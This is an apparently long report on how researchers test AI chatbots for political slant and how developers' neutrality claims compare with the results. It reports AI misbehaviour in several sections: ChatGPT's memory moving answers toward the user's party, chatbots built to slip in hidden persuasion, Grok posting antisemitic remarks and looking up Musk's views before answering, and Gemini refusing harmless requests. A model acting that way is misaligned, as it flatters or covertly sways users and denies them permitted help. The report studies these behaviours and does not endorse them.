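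Quizzes can also measure something other than what their labels suggest. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires, ten times each. A model's scores hardly changed between runs, and nearly all the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. But the Compass's social scale, which is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, barely correlated (0.05) with the authority scale of another questionnaire, SapplyValues. It correlated much more strongly (−0.64) with that questionnaire's scale for cultural progressivism. A model that scores as libertarian on the Compass may simply give progressive answers about culture, whatever its answers about state power.

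### Why Grok lands on both sides

The results for Grok conflict more than those for any other chatbot. In 2025, American readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning of eight companies' models, yet Grok 4 ranked second out of six for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had eight models play a character in 20 political dilemmas, such as a friend asking for support after their city becomes a sanctuary for immigrants, and had versions of Grok, GPT and Claude score the values in the answers.

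| Test | What it measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, early 2025 | Slant that readers saw in answers | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Hall, late summer 2025 | The same, with newer models | Furthest left |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equal help with opposing requests | 96%, second of six models |
| Brookings | Political Compass | Clear move to the right since an earlier test |
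| Brookings | Pew's quiz | "Establishment liberal" |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Slant in answers about the news | Leans right |
| *The Washington Post*, June 2026 | Sides included in 30 words | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Khetan and Khetan, 2026 | Values in role-play | Slightly right of zero, possibly by chance |

Part of the explanation is that xAI changed Grok. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk, xAI's head, called this an "idiotic response" and the next day released a new version that named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a *New York Times* comparison which found that Grok's answers moved right on more than half the questions between the May and July versions. But new versions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok still came out furthest left in Hall's test of models from as late as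 that summer.

The tests also define neutrality differently, so the same model can rightly be judged left-leaning by one and neutral by another. A model might argue for a higher minimum wage when asked whether it should rise, but write excellent speeches both for and against a rise when asked for each. Readers would call the first answer left-leaning, while the two speeches would pass Anthropic's test.

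A chatbot can also look balanced on average while giving one-sided answers. Schorr describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced chatbots in the *Post*'s test. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer. Grok did so only 27% of the time, and its total looks even because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out. Grok's overall balance is therefore little help to someone who asks it only one question.

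Finally, zero on a scale may not mean neutral. Khetan and Khetan used a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), and wrote a response meant to be balanced to check their judges. The judges gave it 15.5. If 15.5 is treated as neutral, GPT's score drops from 29 to 13.5 and Claude's from 25 to 9.5, while Grok's moves from −8 to −23.5, a clearer lean to the right.

OpenAI's models lean left in all of these tests that report a direction for them. The methods have different flaws, so their agreement is better evidence than any one score.

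### When ChatGPT remembers the user

The tests described so far gave the models no information about who was asking. CITP instead examined the answers that 160 American ChatGPT users got in their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the last days before the midterms. They lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of questions through each account, including how tariffs had affected the country and who a voter should choose if they cared most about the cost of living.

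Each question was put to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, because its wording changes every time. Comparing the two answers without memory shows how much slant varies by chance, and any further difference between answers with and without memory is the effect of memory. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the answers with no indication of which had been given with memory on.

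That further difference, the 0.12 SD reported earlier, does not show which way the answers moved, so CITP also checked whether memory moved them towards the participant's own party. It did, by an average of 0.10 SD (p < 0.05, so chance alone would seldom produce a shift that large), or roughly 0.08 of a point on the seven-point scale.

The effect is small, and few users would notice it. But an average can hide larger changes in individual answers. The average would be the same if memory moved one answer in ten by 0.8 of a point and didn't change the others.

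The judges found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Memory did not substantially change the sources or the tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. Some of that emphasis may be reasonable, because a user who has often asked about the price of insulin might want to read about health policy first, even if it is the strongest issue for the party they already prefer.

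CITP warns that these preliminary numbers may change as it refines the method and data. The participants were people willing to install an extension that queried their accounts, and they used only one company's chatbot. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalisation, so the comparison captures only the effect of memory.

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not adopt a viewpoint because it has guessed what the user would like. If the result holds up, ChatGPT breaks that rule slightly. The result is compatible with OpenAI's bias scores, which come from a fixed list of questions asked without a user's history. It is also compatible with the estimate that under 0.01% of answers show signs of bias. Real traffic presumably includes personalised answers, but a grader that reads one answer at a time can't detect that another user would have got a different one.

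### The chatbot and the programming interface

Most outside researchers query models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Ordinary API requests include no memory of the user, so these tests miss the effect that CITP found. These requests also lack the system prompt and some of the tools and filters that the developer adds to the chatbot.

These differences can greatly change behaviour. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience, half on ChatGPT's website and half through the API. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way, so researchers can't correct API results by a fixed amount. One API model's behaviour also reversed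 between tests two months apart. If political answers are as unstable, a neutrality score could go out of date without any announcement.

In a larger comparison, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026) sent identical prompts to the API and consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. They turned memory off and prevented or discouraged web searches, so neither is a likely cause of the gap. Adding copies of the system prompts that circulate online did not reliably close it, although those copies may be incomplete or outdated.

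Neither study measured political slant, so the size of the gap on political questions is unknown. This uncertainty applies to critics' results as much as to developers'. Sakhawat et al. and Khetan and Khetan also tested models through a programming interface, so their findings may not describe what people see in the chatbots.

### What chatbots find when they search

OpenAI left web search out of its bias test, but chatbots need it to answer many questions about a current election. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of such answers in *Politico*. They focused on 12 partisan websites made to look like local news, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one of these sites, and that only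 one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

The sites' names reveal little about who is behind them. *The Alaska Independent* and *The Alaska Navigator* both covered the state's Senate race. American Independent Media was behind the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans, was behind the second. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. The chatbot users in CNTI's interviews rarely clicked on links, so few people would probably discover who owns the sites.

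ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The analysts built their prompts around the 12 sites, so these rates don't measure how often chatbots cite partisan sites when asked ordinary election questions. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so small differences in rank also mean little.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. A search system that favoured recent, local-looking articles could therefore produce the imbalance without any political preference, though users would see the same links whatever the cause.

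Citing a slanted source doesn't always make an answer slanted. Brookings found that Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. The audit is better evidence that chatbots conceal who is behind a source than that their answers are biased.

NewsGuard also benefits commercially if people worry about chatbots' sources, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. *Politico* did not independently repeat the audit. But a month later, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported a similar problem. ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

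Chatbots also differ more generally in the sources they cite. For 18 days before the election, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races (*Inside AI's election news diet*). Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. Different sources may not produce different slants, but finding out whether they do requires a test with web search.

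### Long conversations and other languages

A chatbot might start out neutral and take sides as a conversation goes on. Khetan and Khetan tested for this by increasing the pressure on the models over four stages. The models' answers were much firmer than their answers to a direct question (4.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), but their average position on the left-right scale barely moved between the first stage and the last. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios were scripted. Sycophancy seems most likely to affect political answers when a real user spends an hour pushing the model towards their own opinions, which the study did not test.

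The clearest evidence on languages other than English concerns accuracy. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's full report on its election test, found that 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish. Greenwood's article gives a lower Spanish figure of 45%, which seems to be the share of answers that were not accurate and complete. All six models did worse in Spanish, but they rejected false claims about elections at similar rates in both languages. Five of the six models were tested through an API, all without any user history.

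Researchers in Denmark gave several models a quiz from the country's 2022 general election that matches voters with candidates. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the quiz placed every model at the centre or to the left of it. This resembles the American results, but the centre of Danish politics is in a different place, so a developer that balanced its answers between Republicans and Democrats would not necessarily balance them between Danish parties.

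### What the claims leave out

The table sets the main claims beside the tests behind them. "Other languages" means languages other than English.

| Claim | What the company tested | What it left out | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: models stay "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts | About 500 questions in American English | Memory, web search, long conversations, other languages | Schorr: 80% of ChatGPT's 30-word answers gave only a left-leaning position |
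| OpenAI, 2025: under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of bias | A sample of real traffic, one answer at a time | The rate among political answers; differences between users | CITP: memory moved answers 0.10 SD towards the user's side |
| OpenAI, 2026: monitoring keeps ChatGPT "politically neutral" | The 2025 test, which OpenAI cites again | Web search, memory, long conversations, other languages | Novaknown: 70.8% of ChatGPT's answers in NewsGuard's audit cited a partisan site |
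| Anthropic, 2025–26: Claude scores 94% to 99% for even-handedness | 1,350 pairs of short requests, mainly about American politics | Memory, web searches about current races, long conversations, other languages | de la Fuente and colleagues: Claude's accuracy on voting questions was 14 points lower in Spanish |
| Google, 2026: Gemini's design favours no ideology | Its statement to the *Post* names no test | All four | Schorr: 93% of Gemini's 30-word answers gave both sides |

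## What goes wrong when a neutrality claim exceeds measured behaviour?

Outside tests suggest that some chatbots are less neutral than their developers say. Because of this gap, users may check answers less carefully than they should, and developers could lose their trust or face legal trouble. Answers could also get worse if a developer responds by training its chatbot to look neutral. Experiments show that a slanted chatbot can influence people who don't notice the slant, but nobody seems to have tested how much a promise of neutrality adds to that influence.

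### Influence that users don't notice

Someone who believes a source is neutral has less reason to check it or to wonder what it left out. Most of the relevant experiments test only whether people notice a slant and resist it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans talk to a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. About half were Democrats and half Republicans. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds between four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among participants whose chatbot leaned against their own party.

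| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Only 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was likely or definitely biased, which is not much better than guessing. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that those who noticed the bias were less influenced by it, but the comparison covered fewer than 200 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people before a conversation does reduce a chatbot's influence. Perhaps people who are told in advance that a chatbot is biased against their party look for flaws, while those who only sense a bias may still think the advice is good.

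The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised a more equitable society. This kind of slant, like a sycophantic chatbot's choice of facts, is hard to spot in a single answer.

The best-known evidence on voters comes from experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that after about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025),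 a press release on the study, reports similar effects in Canada and Poland. Facts and evidence were more persuasive than talk about personality, but some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

These participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a chatbot presented as neutral. A hidden slant might persuade people more because they aren't on their guard, or less because the chatbot has to be subtle.

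A field experiment suggests that a chatbot has much less influence when it argues subtly than when it argues openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After a month, it began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 SD. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved another group's opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

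One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention. But even among people who received the hidden arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.07 SD, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

A side experiment on the same platform more closely resembles asking a slanted chatbot about politics. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either quietly favourable to it or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant therefore seems to matter mainly when users raise the topic themselves.

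Few conversations are of that kind. By Anthropic's figures, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude during a week in September 2026. But the advice can be very direct. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt did not. The voter had told Claude her politics and her goal, so the recommendation isn't evidence of a hidden slant, but it does show how much a voter may rely on a chatbot's judgment. McQue (2026) also reported, the day before the midterms, that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

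### Does the promise itself make people less careful?

None of these experiments told participants that a chatbot was neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that an earlier study measured people's beliefs about chatbots' neutrality but did not try to change them. The closest tests make people more suspicious, which is the opposite of what a neutrality claim does.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can follow instructions to manipulate people, and may emphasise one side. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect on political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

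In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in Britain talk to a persuasive chatbot. When participants received no notice, the chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labelling the content as AI-generated made no difference, but showing participants the chatbot's instructions reduced the shift to 6.3 points.

If suspicion can halve a chatbot's influence, a promise of neutrality might restore some of it by removing the suspicion. This would be good if the chatbot were accurate but bad if it were slanted. Flattery also had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, though this is only a correlation. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that neutrality claims make users careless. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same slanted chatbot and telling only one group that the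 chatbot had passed a neutrality test.

### Gemini's images in 2024

A false claim can also backfire when people discover the truth. In its published principles at the start of 2024, Google said it would strive to make "high-quality and accurate information" available through AI. That February, it gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people. About three weeks later, users began posting historically inaccurate results, including female popes and American Founding Fathers of various races. Some also reported that Gemini refused to draw white families.

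Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within days. Raghavan (2024) apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. According to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*, he said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

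Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then wrote to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called completely unacceptable, according to NPR (2024). He promised structural changes and better testing before launches. He also wrote, as quoted by The Decoder, that Google had always tried to give users "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information", and that this was "why people trust" its products. OpenAI made almost the same argument the following year. Fortune (2024) summarised Pichai's memo as an admission that Google had betrayed its users' trust.

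It is unclear whether users lost trust. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 4% in a day, but that reflects investors' expectations. No published survey seems to have measured trust in Gemini shortly before and after the episode. By February 2026 only ChatGPT had more American users, but Google puts Gemini on phones and in its other products, so use could have grown even if many people trusted it less.

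### Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk has presented Grok as an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible, in contrast to "woke" competitors. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It said it would review such changes more strictly and published Grok's prompts.

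Two months later, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised. It attributed the behaviour mainly to outdated code that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Within days, users also found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions, and xAI changed the prompt again.

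Musk's promise to "fix" Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation contradicted the claim of truth-seeking more directly than the malfunctions did. xAI could call the malfunctions mistakes, but Musk promised this change because he disliked the answer. Grok's new answer was low birth rates, a subject on which Musk had campaigned for years.

There do not seem to be any before-and-after figures for trust in Grok either. The Pentagon still announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI six days after the antisemitic posts, alongside similar contracts for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

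Two experiments give a rough idea of how users react to a slanted chatbot. In the field experiment, people whose chatbot quietly argued about basic income rated it as slightly more biased than the comparison group. They were also less willing to recommend it or to keep using it, both by 0.11 SD. But their trust in it was no lower, and they used it about as much during the study, when they were being paid to. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Neither experiment involved a broken promise, which could make people angrier. The evidence therefore suggests that a slant leads to a modest loss of goodwill, but it doesn't show that being found out does lasting damage to a developer.

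### When can a neutrality claim be illegal?

American law forbids companies to deceive consumers but allows what courts call "puffery", meaning boasts too vague for anyone to prove false. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, but "contains no caffeine" is a factual claim that a laboratory can check.

The closest precedent on political neutrality is *Prager University v. Google*, decided by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in February 2020. PragerU, a conservative media organisation, complained that YouTube restricted some of its videos while advertising itself as a home for free expression. The court rejected the false advertising claim because YouTube's statements about giving everyone a voice were opinion or puffery. It also rejected PragerU's free-speech claim, because the First Amendment restrains the government and YouTube is a private company. The judges held that an executive's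 description of YouTube to Congress as a neutral public forum did not make it one.

The ruling protects lofty statements about values, but it leaves open how a court would treat a more specific claim about a chatbot's answers. "Truth-seeking" is probably vague enough to count as puffery. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias is much easier to check, at least with access to the data. "Politically neutral" falls between the two. A company could argue that the phrase has no agreed meaning, but that argument is weaker if the company cites a test to support its claim of neutrality.

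A claim can be deceptive even if its figure is accurate, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, considers how a reasonable consumer would understand it. If consumers took the 0.01% to mean that ChatGPT's political answers are almost never biased, OpenAI might have to defend that impression as well as the figure. The deception must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that neutrality is immaterial, because it has written that people can learn from ChatGPT only if they trust it to be objective.

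The FTC has acted against a claim of unbiased AI, though not a political one. In December 2024, it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, wrote separately that because IntelliVision had not defined "bias", it had to be able to support its claim under every reasonable meaning consumers might give the word. That standard would be hard for chatbot developers to meet, because reasonable people disagree about what political bias is.

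On 11 December 2025, the day the government issued M-26-04, President Trump also ordered the FTC to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models, including when it overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. This part of his executive order was aimed more at the states than at developers' neutrality claims.

State attorneys general have made more direct accusations. Five days after Google apologised for Gemini's images, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, wrote to the company (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). He argued that its promise of accurate information could be deceptive under state law if it had designed Gemini to put politics first. Google had warned users that Gemini might be inaccurate, but Knudsen argued that this warning did not cover deliberate inaccuracies.

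That is a sensible distinction, but it leaves Knudsen a lot to prove. Google said it would "strive" for accuracy, so bad answers alone would not make the statement false. Knudsen would need evidence that Google never had that goal, and his letter relied largely on news reports and posts on X. He therefore asked for internal communications as well as an explanation of each answer.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent similar letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Several chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rate the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers misleading, demanded documents, and suggested that the companies might be violating the state's consumer-protection law. According to press reports, Microsoft's chatbot had declined to rank the presidents.

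Bailey's case looks weaker than Knudsen's. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is largely a matter of opinion, so there is no correct order for a company to misrepresent. But such a complaint is easier to bring against a developer that advertises its chatbot as having no political opinions, because giving one at all would contradict the advertisement. Even if letters like these never lead to a court case, companies must pay lawyers and may have to hand over documents. Developers that sell to the government may face separate contract duties under M-26-04.

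### False balance and refusals

A developer that fears such accusations could make its chatbot more accurate and fair, or it could just make the answers look more symmetrical. The latter can produce false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if it were evenly disputed.

Journalists trying to be neutral have made this mistake. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles in the sample gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that it was entirely natural. By then, most climate scientists accepted the human contribution.

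False balance can mislead people even when they have the correct figures. The psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts agreed and disagreed with a statement, and also gave some participants a comment from each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts were more divided. A chatbot that adds "but some experts disagree" to every answer could have the same effect.

There is less evidence that political pressure has made chatbots do this. In April 2025, Meta said it wanted its Llama models to explain both sides of contentious issues. Soon afterwards, the LGBT advocacy group GLAAD complained that Llama 4 was bringing up conversion therapy, which the main American medical associations reject. GLAAD is an interested party and its complaint was about some answers, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

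Knudsen's letter shows how the pressure can arise. His examples of Gemini's bias included its answer that the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory "lacks substantial evidence". He pointed out that the FBI and the Energy Department both considered a leak the most likely origin. He did not mention that the Energy Department held this view with low confidence, or that several other agencies leaned towards a natural origin. An accurate answer would include all of this, but a developer mainly concerned with avoiding another letter might be tempted to leave out the facts that weaken the theory.

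Refusing to answer is another way to avoid blame. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections before the 2024 campaign, and in early 2025 the chatbot still sometimes declined to say who the president was. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the two parties from 0 to 100, nearly all declined or gave both parties 50. Brookings suggests that training models to decline certain prompts may be beneficial, whereas under OpenAI's rules, refusing to discuss a controversial topic is a form of bias. Both positions are reasonable for different questions, because users need an explanation of what is on the ballot far more than they need a rating of the Democrats.

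### The case for ambitious claims

Developers could avoid some of these risks by saying nothing about neutrality, but critics would then have fewer public commitments to hold them to. Knudsen used Google's own principles against it. The Office of Senator Lummis did the same in a letter that questioned Google about its commitment to transparency, because the company had apologised for Gemini's images without publicly acknowledging the problems with its written answers.

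Scrutiny works better when a company also publishes the means to check its claim. xAI had released Grok's prompts after the first scandal, so outsiders could see which instruction the company added before the second scandal and when it removed that instruction. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent audits can detect it. Some slants would be harder to detect, such as one that appears only when ChatGPT remembers the user, but auditors can look for them if they know what the company has promised.

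The law on puffery partly discourages companies from making neutrality claims that outsiders can test. It gives the most protection to vague slogans, which are useless as standards, and the least to specific claims. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer "truth-seeking" to a published error rate, even though the error rate would tell users far more.

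## What could developers tell users that the evidence supports?

### A narrower claim

OpenAI has told voters that it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT "politically neutral", and it cites its October 2025 test as evidence. A claim limited to what OpenAI tested might read like this:

> In October 2025 we published results for GPT-5 and some older models. We asked each model about 500 questions in American English on 100 political and cultural topics, with no web search and no memory of the user. GPT-5 graded the answers by our own rules. It rated the answers as showing little or no bias when the question was neutral or mildly slanted, and moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. We did not test long conversations or other languages, and these results do not cover GPT-6.

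Users could then tell whether the claim applies to them. A voter asking about next month's Senate race would learn that the test excluded web search, which ChatGPT probably needs for an up-to-date answer. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years with memory on would learn that the test left out that history. CITP found that memory moves answers slightly towards the user's side.

OpenAI would lose a short, reassuring slogan and have to admit that its own model did the grading. Each new release would make the statement look out of date until the company repeated the test. But OpenAI would have less to fear from the FTC, because hardly anyone could take the statement to mean that ChatGPT is never biased.

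Anthropic's November 2025 post contains most of what such a statement needs. In it, Anthropic explains how it configured each model and warns that other measures of bias "might show quite different results" and that scores may vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest. But these caveats come well after the scores, and a headline about a 94% rating leaves them out. They would be more useful in the same sentence as the scores.

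Nobody seems to have tested how users react to a narrow claim. The nearest evidence comes from the message telling people that developers try to reduce bias but no system is perfectly neutral. It made no detectable difference to ChatGPT's influence. This should reassure companies that are afraid to admit limits, but it also suggests that caveats may not make users more careful.

### Warning labels

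A shorter option is a permanent notice in the chat window. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested notices about sycophancy on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot, as in the earlier research on personal disputes. About a quarter of participants saw no notice. The rest saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat for all eight turns:

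- **Basic.** The chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy.** The chatbot is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- **Impact.** The same warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the chatbot's integrity (moral trust) and capability (performance trust) from 0 to 7, and the objectivity of its answers from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or make amends. The basic banner had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. The table shows the effects of the other two banners compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

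| Rating | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity of the answers | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

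Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The evidence is strongest for making amends, on which the impact banner had essentially no effect. It is weaker for people's belief that they were in the right. The banner's estimated effect on that belief was almost as large as its effect on perceived objectivity, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.20 to 0.02) includes effects larger than 0.15 SD, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. So the warning may have had a small effect on that belief that the experiment could not confirm.

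In other experiments, warnings cut a chatbot's influence by a quarter to a half. Those chatbots were trying to change people's minds, whereas this one told people what they wanted to hear. A warning may give someone a reason to reject an unwelcome argument but do little against a welcome one. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways too. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju that fits it. It found that, in political discussions, warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident.

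If the guess is right, a notice that a chatbot may be politically biased would least help users who share the chatbot's politics. A liberal who reads that ChatGPT may lean left could rate it as less objective and still accept its five convenient facts about gun control. A conservative who reads the notice might discount accurate answers along with slanted ones, as people did when a warning made them suspicious of a chatbot that was correcting their misconceptions. The company could also point to the notice as proof that it had dealt with the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend improving the model's behaviour instead, for example by having it include several perspectives or ask questions that help users reason.

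### Neutrality as a matter of degree

A developer could also say that its chatbot approximates neutrality. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that this is the most anyone can achieve. They point out that the idea of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance, and that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict the consequences of an answer. Training data and human raters introduce their own biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some slanted answers.

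"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Can withhold information people need, such as what their rights are |
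| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information instead | Can frustrate users or subtly endorse something |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
| One chatbot | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike, whoever asks | Rules out useful personalisation |
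| One chatbot | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's politics | Can reinforce users' biases |
| One chatbot | System transparency | Documenting the chatbot's slant | The slant remains |
| All chatbots | Neutrality through diversity | Offering chatbots with different slants | Users may get contradictory answers |

Reflective neutrality, in which a chatbot agrees with everyone, stretches the word "neutrality" too far, and OpenAI's rules forbid it. Uniform neutrality is a much better basis for a public promise because outsiders can test it by comparing the answers that different people get.

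The right technique also depends on the question. Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. They thought a model should present several views when asked about political opinions, and GPT-4o did so on 99.3% of those questions. They thought questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%. Someone who disagrees with the researchers about which rights are beyond dispute would score Claude differently.

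One proposal for informing users is a "Political Nutrition Label", which would break down a chatbot's slant by topic, such as economic and social issues, and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. Each country and language would need its own label. The comparison with food is a little optimistic, because scientists agree on how to measure salt but not political slant. Grok came out left-leaning on some tests and right-leaning on others, so its label would depend on which test the company chose.

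Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, a chatbot can be close enough to neutral for practical use, so the impossibility does not excuse a large slant. It does mean that a company's claim to be "neutral" is incomplete unless the company adds how close it came and by what measure.

### Does neutrality favour the status quo?

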